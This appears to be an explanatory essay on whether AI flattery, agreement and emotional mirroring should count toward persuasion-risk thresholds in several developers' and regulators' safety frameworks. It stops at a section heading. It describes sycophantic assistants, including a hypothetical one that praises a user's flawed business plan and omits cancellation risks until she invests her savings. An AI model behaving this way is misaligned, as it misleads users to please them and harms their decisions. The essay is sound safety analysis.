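# Flattery, agreement and emotional mirroring in AI persuasion risk thresholds

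## Flattery, agreement and mirroring as influence, and how influence is measured

AI assistants sometimes influence users by giving them good reasons, and sometimes more simply, by praising them, agreeing with them or mirroring their mood. Developers and regulators have set persuasion thresholds, which are levels of persuasive or manipulative power at which they require safeguards. It is an open question whether influence through praise, agreement and mirroring should count toward these thresholds.

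Suppose a woman plans to sell soup to offices by subscription and has a spreadsheet in which no customer ever cancels. She pastes it into an AI assistant and writes that she is thrilled and about to invest $20,000 of her savings. The assistant calls the plan brilliant, agrees that there is demand and matches her excited tone. It doesn't mention cancellations, and she goes on to invest the money.

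Nobody had told the assistant to persuade her to do anything, and it needed no clever argument or special knowledge of her. She was already leaning toward investing when she asked, so the assistant may not have changed her decision. Should a scale built to detect dangerous persuasion count this conversation?

### The terms

Flattery is praise given to please, whether or not it is deserved or sincere. The soup seller might read, "You clearly have a gift for business." The philosophers Eylon and Heyd (2008) point out in *Flattery* that a flatterer can say something true. Even then, the compliment is worthless as information, because the flatterer would have said the same thing if it were false and useful. Batista and Griffiths (2026) open *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with a similar case. A user floats an idea for a research paper, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro replies,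 "This is a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic." That may have been true, but the user cannot tell from the reply.

Opinion conformity is agreeing with a person's views to be liked, for example by saying, "You're right, offices are crying out for this." The science-video publisher JoVE describes a more careful version, in which the speaker agrees on the issues that matter to the other person and disagrees on minor ones to avoid suspicion.

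Emotional mirroring means reflecting a person's mood back in tone and words, as in "I'm so excited for you, this is huge!" *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, measures it by pairing each user message with the chatbot's next reply, scoring both for several emotions, and fitting a line through the pairs. A slope of 0.3 for joy would mean that each extra point of joy in the user's message goes with an extra 0.3 points in the reply. Some developers may want their chatbots to mirror users. When a user shares good news, *CompanionBench* (2026), a test for AI companions, gives its top score only to replies that match the user's energy and pace.

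Flattery, agreement and mirroring can all be forms of ingratiation, which is behaviour aimed at making a particular person like you, usually to gain something. Ingratiation also includes favours, smiles and shows of interest. An AI assistant might say, "I always love hearing about your business, ask me anything, any time." Whether an act counts as ingratiation depends on its motive. In Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, helping a friend study for an exam counts if you want to borrow the friend's car later, but not if you are just being helpful. Edward Jones, the social psychologist whose 1964 book shaped the field, went further and called such behaviour "illicitly designed" in his definition, which *Please Like Me*, a paper on office politics, still uses. Vonk adds that people often ingratiate themselves without noticing.

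Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, identify motive as the main difference between human and AI flattery. They argue that people flatter to advance their own goals, while the same outputs from an AI system come from its training data and the objectives its developers chose. The human terms therefore fit an assistant only if they describe the form of its replies without implying a motive.

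Sycophancy is AI researchers' usual term for a model's tendency to agree with or praise users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describe it as insincere or servile praise of the powerful, usually for advantage. A sycophantic model might tell a user "Your cancellation figures look fine to me" when it would have flagged the same figures for a neutral questioner. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement by that contrast, as echoing a claim that contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. *ELEPHANT* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes any excessive protection of the user's self-image, or "face", so the assistant's silence about cancellations could count too.

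Every one of these definitions needs some standard of what the user deserved to hear, because agreeing with a user who is right is simply accurate. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) sets such a standard for praise. It scores how much praise a reply contains, P, and estimates how much the situation warrants, W, which is higher the more the user's contribution exceeds what one would expect of that user. The excess is P − W, or zero if the reply contains less praise than is warranted. For a reply that scores 0.8, a five-year-old who has just added 5 and 5 might warrant 0.7, leaving an excess of 0.1. A mathematics professor who has done the same sum might warrant only 0.1, leaving an excess of 0.7. The measure is separate from agreement, since a reply can disagree with a user and still praise her too much.

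### Why assistants drift toward these habits

A training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) explains much of this. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any answer. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting behaviour. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer those that agree with the user, the reward model can learn that preference, and training can strengthen it.

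*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how the enlargement happens. In its idealised version of the training, the final probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the training favours higher rewards. Suppose the soup seller's assistant initially agrees with her in 40% of its replies, and every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correcting one. With these rewards, the share of agreeing replies rises to 64% if β is 1 and to 83% if β is 2.

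Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user had stated a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting more strongly for reward made answers to those questions more sycophantic, but made answers less sycophantic where correction scored higher. They suggest that raters may prefer agreement because a supportive answer feels better to read or because they share the user's mistake.

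Human ratings probably explain only part of models' tendency to agree with users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded the answers in three public collections of human preferences. In the collection with the largest lean toward agreement, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time; the rest were ties. In the collection with the smallest lean, the gap was 1.5 points. The lean was often largest where the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate. There were exceptions. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models' answers, the lean was 23 points on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid.

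Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at two other sources of pressure. Developers can use an AI judge instead of people to grade answers, and a judge whose rubric stresses values like empathy or supportiveness may reward giving in to the user. In an experiment on one small model, with values picked because they seemed likely to cause trouble, such rubrics produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that downplayed the same values. The other source acts after training. Placing a user's profile directly before her question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

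### Capability, propensity and efficacy

It is easy to run together three different questions about the soup seller's assistant.

One question is about capability, or what a model can do when someone sets it up or instructs it to do it. In this case, the question is whether the model could talk her into investing. A tester might instruct it to win her over with praise and see whether it can find the right things to say.

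Another is how often it praises weak plans when nobody has asked it to. If 1,000 people bring the assistant plans as shaky as hers, under ordinary settings, and 300 of them get praise they haven't earned, its propensity for unearned praise under those conditions is 30%. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it "tends to do".

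Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after the interaction, compared with a control group. In this example, it is how many more of those 1,000 people invest than would have without the praise. Efficacy depends as much on the people as on the assistant, so studying the assistant alone is not enough to measure it.

A model can score high on one of these and low on another. It might write excellent flattery on request but rarely flatter unprompted, or it might flatter every user without influencing any of them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which is therefore less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skills suggest. The paper also notes that more capability generally improves performance on a task, whereas a propensity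 often has a suitable range, with problems above and below it. Praise appears to fit this pattern, since an assistant that never told anyone their work was good would also be failing its users.

Efficacy figures depend on what the model was told to do. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a hidden goal in two conditions, and told it to use particular manipulative tactics in only one of them. In both conditions the model had a side to argue for, unlike the soup seller's assistant.

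### How an experiment turns influence into a number

The finance task in that study is close to the soup seller's situation. Participants first said how they would split $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. About two thirds were then randomly assigned to discuss the choice for at least five exchanges with the model, which argued for one of the funds. The rest, the control group, turned over cards that favoured one of the funds. Everyone then split the money again and could stake a small bonus on their choice.

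Random assignment matters because people who choose to chat with an assistant may differ from people who would rather read. Randomly assigned groups should be alike on average at the start, so a gap at the end is more likely to come from the conversation. The control group matters because people's answers change anyway, if only because they have thought about the question for longer. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided material as well, so their figures measure the effect of the conversation compared with slanted cards, rather than with reading nothing.

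The simplest result is a difference in points. Suppose 200 people read the soup plan and rate it as an investment from 0 to 100. Half of them, picked at random, then discuss it with a flattering assistant, while the other half read a plain fact sheet. The assistant group's average rises 12 points, from 50 to 62, and the fact-sheet group's rises 4, from 50 to 54. The effect of the assistant, relative to the fact sheet, is 12 − 4 = 8 points. This average could mean that the assistant shifted everyone's rating a little, or that it shifted a tenth of the group's ratings by 80 points and did not affect the rest.

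For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone invests, researchers often report an odds ratio. If 40 of the 100 people in the assistant group invest and 60 do not, the odds are 40/60, or 0.67. If 25 people in the fact-sheet group invest and 75 do not, the odds are 25/75, or 0.33. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.0. A ratio of 1.0 would mean no effect, and a ratio below 1.0 would mean that people who talked to the assistant were less likely to invest than those who read the sheet.

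The odds ratio in the example is 2.0, but people were 1.6 times as likely to invest, not twice as likely, because the share of investors went from 25% to 40%. The ratio alone also doesn't show how many people are involved. If 1 person in 100 had invested after reading the sheet and 2 in 100 after talking to the assistant, the odds ratio would again be about 2.0, but with one extra investor per 100 people instead of fifteen. Small samples also make the estimate less precise. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the first result runs from about 1.1 to 3.7, so the data are compatible with anything from a very slight effect to a large one. If the interval had included 1.0, the data would also have been compatible with no effect.

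Researchers can also turn a 0–100 scale into yes-or-no outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues count a "flip" when someone crosses the midpoint to the side that the model or the cards argued for, and a "strengthening" when someone already on that side, or exactly at 50, moves further along it. Someone who moves from 40 to 65 when the model argues in favour has flipped. If the soup seller started at 80, an assistant that favoured her plan could strengthen her view but not flip it.

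Other experiments measure how sure people are. Batista and Griffiths had participants guess the rule behind a series of numbers while chatting with an AI, and rate from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right in the first and third rounds. The measure is the last rating minus the first, so a person who goes from 60 to 85 scores +25 even if the guess is wrong. Whether the guess was right is a separate measure, and both are needed to distinguish someone who has learned something from someone who has only become more certain.

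## What existing persuasion thresholds count

None of the main persuasion thresholds mentions flattery, agreement or mirroring. Most describe an effect on people, whatever tactic produces it, so flattery that changed enough minds could count in principle. But they often add conditions, such as enormous harm, misuse of the model or a strategy behind the influence, which an ordinary assistant's flattery would rarely meet. The developer xAI tracks sycophancy, but as a warning sign that people might lose control of a model rather than as a kind of persuasion.

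### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a persuasion threshold from December 2023 to April 2025. It appeared in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people. The plan covered persuasion, cyberattacks, models that act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI set four risk levels for each. For persuasion they were:

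- **Low:** the model's content is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** it is about as persuasive as typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- **High:** it is about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent".
- **Critical:** it could get "almost anyone" to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest".

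OpenAI committed to releasing a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and to developing it further only if it scored high or below. In one hypothetical case in the plan, a newly trained model reaches high on persuasion. OpenAI would hold the model back until safeguards lowered its score to medium, and would tighten security against thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups.

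The levels are based on how persuasive the content is, regardless of how it persuades. A chatbot that used flattery to change as many minds as an ordinary person does through conversation would reach the medium level, just as it would if it used evidence.

OpenAI measured persuasion this way because of cost. It argued that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, as in a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a highly polished podcast. A model can produce any content up to its own level of persuasiveness for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore defined persuasive capability as the level of human persuasive content that the model can turn into a cheap commodity.

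That reasoning makes flattery harder to classify than it would be from the levels alone. People can already flatter each other easily, so a model that makes compliments easier to produce may not add much. OpenAI argued along these lines about low-quality articles, which it put at the bottom of the scale because they are already "very common and low-impact". Flattery is common too, but experiments are needed to measure its impact. It is also unclear what the model makes easier to get. A single compliment takes little effort, but few people have an attentive listener who is available at any hour and praises every step of their plan. OpenAI itself gave one-to-one conversation as an example of persuasion that takes a lot of effort.

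OpenAI also sketched tests, with placeholders for the results. Some would compare the model's political articles with human ones, or see whether its appeals raised more for charity. Others would check whether it could trick employees into giving up their login details, or persuade them to copy the files that contain the company's model. In one test, people would talk over a long period with a digital "friend", and OpenAI would compare how far their political beliefs moved when the friend was a model and when it was a real person. This test might have picked up the effects of praise and agreement without anyone looking for them, since friends often praise and agree with each other.

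OpenAI planned to run these capability tests on versions of the model tailored to the misuse in question, with and without safeguards, to find the worst that the model could do. The results would not have depended on how often the everyday version of ChatGPT flattered people who hadn't asked for it.

The critical level would also have been very hard to reach by flattery, because a tactic that works mainly on people who already lean one way is unlikely to work on nearly everyone. The soup seller may have acted against her own interest, but she was already keen to invest.

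### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the plan in its second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it says it based partly on a similar framework from Meta:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the capability can closely track the potential for that harm.
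- **Severe:** the harm could include the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of, say, 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not go through the five criteria one by one. It pointed to its definition of severe harm and said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It also left persuasion off its list of capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria but that it is still researching. One entry on that list, about models that carry out long plans without human direction, does mention successful social engineering, which means tricking people into helping an attack.

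Flattery would probably fit these criteria less well than most other kinds of persuasion. It is an old tactic, although a machine that flatters millions of people at once may be new enough to qualify. Its effects may build up slowly, and people can often change their minds back.

Severity is an even bigger obstacle. Suppose flattery leads 5 more people in every 100 with plans like the soup seller's to invest $20,000, and they lose all of it. The added losses average $1,000 per person who consulted the assistant, so it would have to flatter 200 million such people to cause $200 billion in losses.

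OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways. It bans customers from using its models for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. It also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

Reactions to OpenAI's updated safety framework were mixed. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted several critics. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that companies would give risks less priority just as their systems approached them. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion can be far more dangerous to some people, such as children or those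 who know little about AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive".

An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation and other malicious persuasion. He also said that the risk is hard to test for before release and vaguer than the risk that a model will help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

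Radsch's objection is the most relevant to flattery because it concerns the listener rather than the persuader's skill. A tactic could have little effect on the average adult but a large effect on a lonely teenager, and a threshold based on the average would miss that. The anonymous researcher's defence works better for deliberate misuse than for flattery, because terms of service restrict what customers do with a model, and nobody in the soup seller's conversation broke any rules.

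Of the measures OpenAI listed, the Model Spec comes closest to covering her case. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Under the new text, models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully live up to it. The Model Spec describes good behaviour but sets no level of flattery or influence at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back.

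### Manipulation returns to OpenAI's documents

New laws brought the subject back. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules for the most capable models. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks.

OpenAI's governance framework covers "harmful manipulation", which it describes as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. Its general threshold for severe harm is lower than the Preparedness Framework's and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If a model's flattery led a million investors to lose an average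 of $1,000 each, the losses would total $1 billion, but a million separate conversations would be difficult to describe as a single incident.

OpenAI set three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for CBRN weapons and for loss of control. It set none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand for many of these risks.

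There is currently no persuasion threshold that flattery could reach, and monitoring might not help much to detect it. An influence operation tends to leave a pattern, such as many accounts pushing the same message. An assistant that flatters its users leaves no common message to find, because it tells each user that their own plan is good.

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would make further changes to its Preparedness Framework. It described plans for monitoring, alignment and security, but didn't mention persuasion.

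### Google DeepMind's critical capability level

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation with version 3.0 of its safety framework. A CCL is a level of capability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes measures to prevent it. The current text is in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), released in April. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was still the newest version in late September.

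A model reaches this CCL if its manipulative capabilities enable it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must occur over the course of interactions with the model and must reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

Much of this wording is about effects. "Systematically" suggests that the model can do it reliably, and "substantially" that the changes are large, but Google DeepMind gives no figures for either. A flattering assistant might meet only one of these conditions, by having a large effect on a few susceptible users or by making everybody slightly more confident. It is also unclear whether "change" covers making someone more confident in a belief they already held.

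The reference to interactions supports the case for counting flattery, because it means the influence can build up over one or several conversations, as praise and agreement might. Google DeepMind (2026) says the CCL is about "direct human-AI interactions", whereas OpenAI's old levels also covered articles that a model wrote for people to read elsewhere.

Google DeepMind chose the contexts itself. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says the company concentrated on areas where its own experts thought severe harm was least remote. The report distinguishes outcome harms, such as economic or psychological damage, from process harms, which come from how a person is influenced, for instance by bypassing their reasoning. It says the framework "focuses on outcome harms" because the framework is about capabilities. Flattery that clouded people's judgement but led to no bad decisions would therefore not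 count, while even crude flattery would count if it led to severe harm.

The only word in the CCL that concerns the tactic is "manipulative". The framework's glossary describes harmful manipulation as a risk from models with "high manipulative capabilities" but does not explain what makes a capability manipulative. If flattery isn't manipulation, even very effective flattery would fall outside the CCL.

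### What counts as additional harm

A footnote in the framework defines "additional" harm as harm relative to a world without generative AI. This baseline suits weapons, where the worry is that a model will help people do something they otherwise couldn't, but it works less well for flattery.

Suppose 100 people have plans as weak as the soup seller's. Without generative AI, 25 of them invest. If they consult a flattering assistant, 30 do, and if they consult a candid one that points out the missing cancellations, 15 do. The flattering assistant therefore leads to 5 more investors than no AI and 15 more than the candid assistant. Google DeepMind's baseline gives the smaller number because it compares the whole assistant with no assistant. The larger number is a better measure of the flattery's effect.

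Google DeepMind's framework also tends to discount widely available capabilities. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of releasing a model is acceptable, it can consider what other public models can do. If they are just as capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Almost any chatbot can pay compliments, so this comparison could make flattery look unimportant even if it were very persuasive. OpenAI's "net new" criterion has a similar effect, but it compares the model with older tools.

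### Misuse, security and the lower tier

Google DeepMind classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, which it defines as the risk that "threat actors" will use a model's capabilities to cause harm. This definition may be the biggest obstacle to counting an ordinary assistant's flattery. A fraudster who set up a chatbot to flatter pensioners out of their savings would be a threat actor, but no such person was behind the soup seller's assistant. The harm to her therefore doesn't fit the category, even though it could be just as great as the harm to one of the pensioners.

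The framework's other category, which covers AI research and misaligned models, doesn't fit either. It takes propensities into account, but it addresses the risk that a model might undermine human control or dangerously speed up AI development.

Version 3.1 raised the security that Google DeepMind recommends for models that reach the manipulation CCL. The recommended level, "Security Level 2+", builds on the second level of a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, devised for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock threat monitoring to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The company decided against costlier protection because harm from manipulation would unfold relatively slowly and society has ways of defending itself. These measures matter little for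 flattery, because people can get a model that flatters without stealing an advanced one.

The company protects against misuse of a released model mainly by reviewing it before release. A model that reaches the CCL needs a safety case, a structured argument that its developers have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company also sets an alert threshold slightly below the CCL, so that it knows when a model may soon reach it.

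Google DeepMind calls the manipulation CCL "exploratory", as OpenAI calls its own approach, and says it may change the level substantially as research advances. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still has a chapter that assesses the model against the CCL and includes external testing.

Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. Google DeepMind takes proportionate precautions when a model reaches one. This tier looks like a better fit for flattery, which seems more likely to lead to many moderate losses than to a catastrophe. But the only two tracked levels so far cover CBRN weapons and models that are good at evading oversight and understanding their own situation. The company says it may add levels for other risks as its analysis develops.

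### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft made testing for disinformation optional, Goldman and Kahn reported. Appendix 1.4 of the final version lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. OpenAI's governance framework covers the same four risks.

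The Code describes the risk as the "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs. The influence must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The Code gives particular weight to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

"Strategic" is the hardest of these conditions for flattery to meet. It suggests that somebody has a goal and a plan for reaching it. A company that made its assistant flatter users to sell them things would have both. It is less clear that an assistant has a strategy if its flattery is only a by-product of training. The developer chose the training method and benefits when users come back, but calling that strategic uses the word loosely.

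Targeting raises the same problem. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users reaches a large population, but it doesn't obviously target one. The part of the Code about high-stakes decision-makers may fit flattery best, because people have long flattered the powerful, and there may be very few such decision-makers. If a finance minister tried out a budget on an assistant that praised every draft, the minister's misplaced confidence could affect a whole country.

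There is a reasonable argument that most people cannot detect the influence of a compliment, even though they can see the praise. The soup seller could see that the assistant was praising her, but not whether it would have praised a better plan any differently. To find out, she would have had to ask about several plans, or ask the same question while pretending the plan was someone else's, which most people wouldn't think of doing.

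The Code sets no numerical limit on distortion and leaves developers to set their own. OpenAI hasn't yet set one for manipulation, so the Code's wording has little effect on how the company treats flattery.

### A yellow line based on results

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, use two kinds of threshold in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. A red line marks a risk that they consider intolerable, and a yellow line is an earlier warning that a model needs stronger safeguards. Test reports from July 2025 and February 2026 cover persuasion and manipulation separately from deception, and set the yellow line for persuasion by the share of people or models that the tested model persuades.

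This threshold counts crude tactics most readily. A model that persuades 40 people out of 100 scores 40%, whether it used careful arguments or flattery. Evaluators don't have to decide whether the flattery is manipulative or strategic, or estimate the damage to society.

The share of people persuaded is a simple score, but it depends on what counts as being persuaded. If only people who switch sides count, a model that uses flattery to make people more certain of what they already believe scores zero. Testing on other models instead of people is cheaper, but a model may not respond to praise as a person would. The score also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so a model that talked 40 people out of a conspiracy theory would score the same as one that talked 40 people into it.

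### How xAI classifies sycophancy

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is the only one of these developers to mention sycophancy in its risk framework. In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) divides model behaviour into three groups. "Abuse potential" includes how easily users can get around a model's safeguards, and "dual-use capabilities" are skills that can do both good and harm, such as hacking. Sycophancy belongs to the remaining group, "concerning propensities", along with deception.

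xAI's stated worry about these propensities is that they might make it more likely that people lose control of an AI system. It doesn't explain how sycophancy would do this. Perhaps the idea is that a model that tells people what they want to hear will also tell its developers what they want to hear, which would make its faults harder to find. Whatever the reason, the framework does not treat the flattered user's beliefs and decisions as the main concern.

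xAI measures sycophancy with a test that Anthropic introduced, which estimates how often the behaviour appears in regular conversation. The test measures propensity, so it could register flattery from the soup seller's assistant whether or not it changed her mind.

xAI's framework sets no sycophancy limit that a model must meet before release. Its only numerical limit for loss of control is on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on this test, while its limit for answering restricted questions about biology and chemistry is 1 in 20. The company says it plans to add limits based on other tests.

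A limit on MASK scores might catch some sycophancy indirectly, because a model that drops its honest answer under pressure may also drop it to please a user. It would be less likely to catch excessive praise, which doesn't have to contradict anything the model would otherwise say.

xAI continued to test for concerning propensities in later models, including the one in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). Then, in April 2026, it added something closer to a persuasion test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses "harmful manipulation" as a dual-use capability, next to CBRN weapons and cybersecurity, under a newer document called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. Loss of control has its own part of the card.

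xAI therefore has separate places for a model's tendency to flatter and its ability to manipulate. Neither result would tell xAI how many people had made worse decisions because of the flattery.

### The wordings compared

The table sets out what each threshold measures and how far the choice of tactic matters. For xAI, it covers only sycophancy.

| Source | Key wording | What it measures | Does the tactic matter? |
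|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | "persuasive effectiveness" | How persuasive the model can be, mostly compared with human content | No. Flattery would count at whatever level its effect reached. |
| OpenAI, since May 2026 | "strategic distortion of human behavior" | No levels yet; relies mainly on monitoring after release | Probably. The examples are all organised campaigns. |
| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" | Capability that could lead to severe harm if someone misused it, compared with a world without generative AI | Only in that the capability must be "manipulative", which has no definition. |
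| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | "strategic distortion" | Risk from influence on large populations or high-stakes decision-makers; developers set the levels | Partly. Flattery as a by-product of training may not be strategic. |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 and 2026 | "yellow line" | Share of people or models persuaded | No. Any tactic that persuades counts. |
| xAI, 2025 | "propensity for sycophancy" | How often the model is sycophantic; no limit set | Yes. Sycophancy counts even if it changes nobody's mind. |

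## Why a tactic's sophistication and its effect are separate

Several of these thresholds seem to count influence only if it is sophisticated. "Strategic distortion" suggests a plan, and "high manipulative capabilities" suggests unusual skill. But a tactic's sophistication is separate from its effect on people's views, and experiments have found only an inconsistent link between the two.

### What "sophisticated" can mean

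The word covers at least five things, and a tactic can have some of them without the others.

Skill here means how hard a tactic is to carry out well. Anyone can tell the soup seller that her plan is brilliant, but building a case from the cancellation rates of similar businesses takes research and clear writing.

Planning means using earlier messages to prepare a person for later ones. A fraudster might be friendly for three weeks before mentioning money, whereas a compliment can work in a single message.

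An assistant may have anything from no information about a person to their full life history. It can agree with the soup seller using only the opinion she has just typed, but it needs information about her private worries to address them.

A tactic is scarce if few people could or would use it. OpenAI's old threshold relied on scarcity when it compared models with human content. A tactic can be scarce because it is difficult or just because it is tedious, such as praising forty drafts of a business plan, which most people could do but few would.

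Difficulty of detection means how hard it is for someone to notice the influence. It doesn't depend on skill. A clumsy lie can succeed if nobody checks it, and listeners can easily tell that even a superb speech is meant to persuade them.

The table gives rough placings for typical cases.

| Tactic | Skill | Planning | Knowledge of the person | Scarcity among people | Difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
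| Flattery | Low | None | Little | Low, unless it is constant | Medium: the praise is visible but its insincerity may not be |
| Agreement | Very low | None | Only the person's stated view | Low | High if the person already feels sure |
| Emotional mirroring | Low | None | The person's current mood | Low to medium, because people have moods of their own | Medium to high |
| Tailored argument | High | Some | A lot | Medium to high | Low: it looks like an argument |
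| Long covert campaign | Medium to high | High | Varies | High | High, by design |

Flattery, agreement and mirroring score low on skill and planning, but they can be hard to detect. Agreement may be the hardest, because someone who thinks she is right has little reason to wonder why the assistant agrees. These tactics also have skilled versions, such as agreement mixed with minor disagreements.

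A threshold that required sophistication would therefore have to specify which kind, because the soup seller's assistant would not meet a requirement for planning but might meet one for influence that people struggle to notice.

### Two hard cases

Suppose an assistant answers every business plan with the same words: "This is genius. You were born to do this." The reply doesn't draw on the user's spreadsheet or any information about the user. Researchers randomly assign 2,000 people with shaky plans, half to use the assistant and half to read a plain fact sheet. Of the 1,000 who use the assistant, 350 invest, compared with 250 of the 1,000 who read the fact sheet. The assistant has added about 10 investors per 100 people, although a reader of the transcripts would call its flattery clumsy.

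This could easily happen if many of those people were already close to investing, because someone near a decision needs only a small push.

This flattering assistant changes decisions even though it lacks skills such as choosing words carefully or understanding the listener. Someone could still call it skilled because it gets results, but then the word adds nothing to what the experiment has measured, and a threshold can do without it.

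Suppose an assistant writes each person an excellent analysis of why they should wait. For the soup seller, it estimates how many customers will cancel, responds to each of her hopes and predicts the month her savings will run out. A panel of economists gives the analyses full marks. Yet 250 of the 1,000 people who receive one invest, the same number as in the fact-sheet group. Perhaps they stopped reading on the second page, or were already committed to their plans.

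A developer might still worry about an assistant that could argue this well for something harmful, because an argument that fails with one audience may work with another, or after a few changes. Sophistication could be a useful early warning, but only if more sophisticated tactics tend to have larger effects.

### Judging quality and measuring effect

People often judge persuasion by looking at the text instead of its readers. An evaluation by OpenAI's o3 model shows how easy it is to confuse the two. In his post on OpenAI's updated safety framework, Mowshowitz reported that o3 judged the company's argument for dropping persuasion "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". The quotation describes OpenAI's reasoning, but out of context it sounds like a test result about o3's own persuasiveness. The model also recommended that OpenAI bring persuasion back, at least as a subject for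 research.

o3 used "unconvincing" to describe the quality of OpenAI's argument, though the word sounds like a claim about its effect. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to test whether the argument changed people's minds. An argument that o3 rated poorly might still persuade the public.

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from 2024, tests persuasion by having raters compare persuasive writing by models and humans. Raters judged a response from GPT-4o or one of the o1 models more persuasive than a randomly selected human response roughly 80 to 90% of the time. OpenAI concluded that the models argued strongly but were not clearly superhuman, a label it reserved for scores above the 95th percentile. These ratings measure how persuasive the texts seemed, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

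Flattery is especially hard to score by having raters compare two texts, because the rater is not the person being flattered. "You clearly have a gift for business" has little effect on someone reading about a stranger's soup company.

### What changed opinions in the largest study

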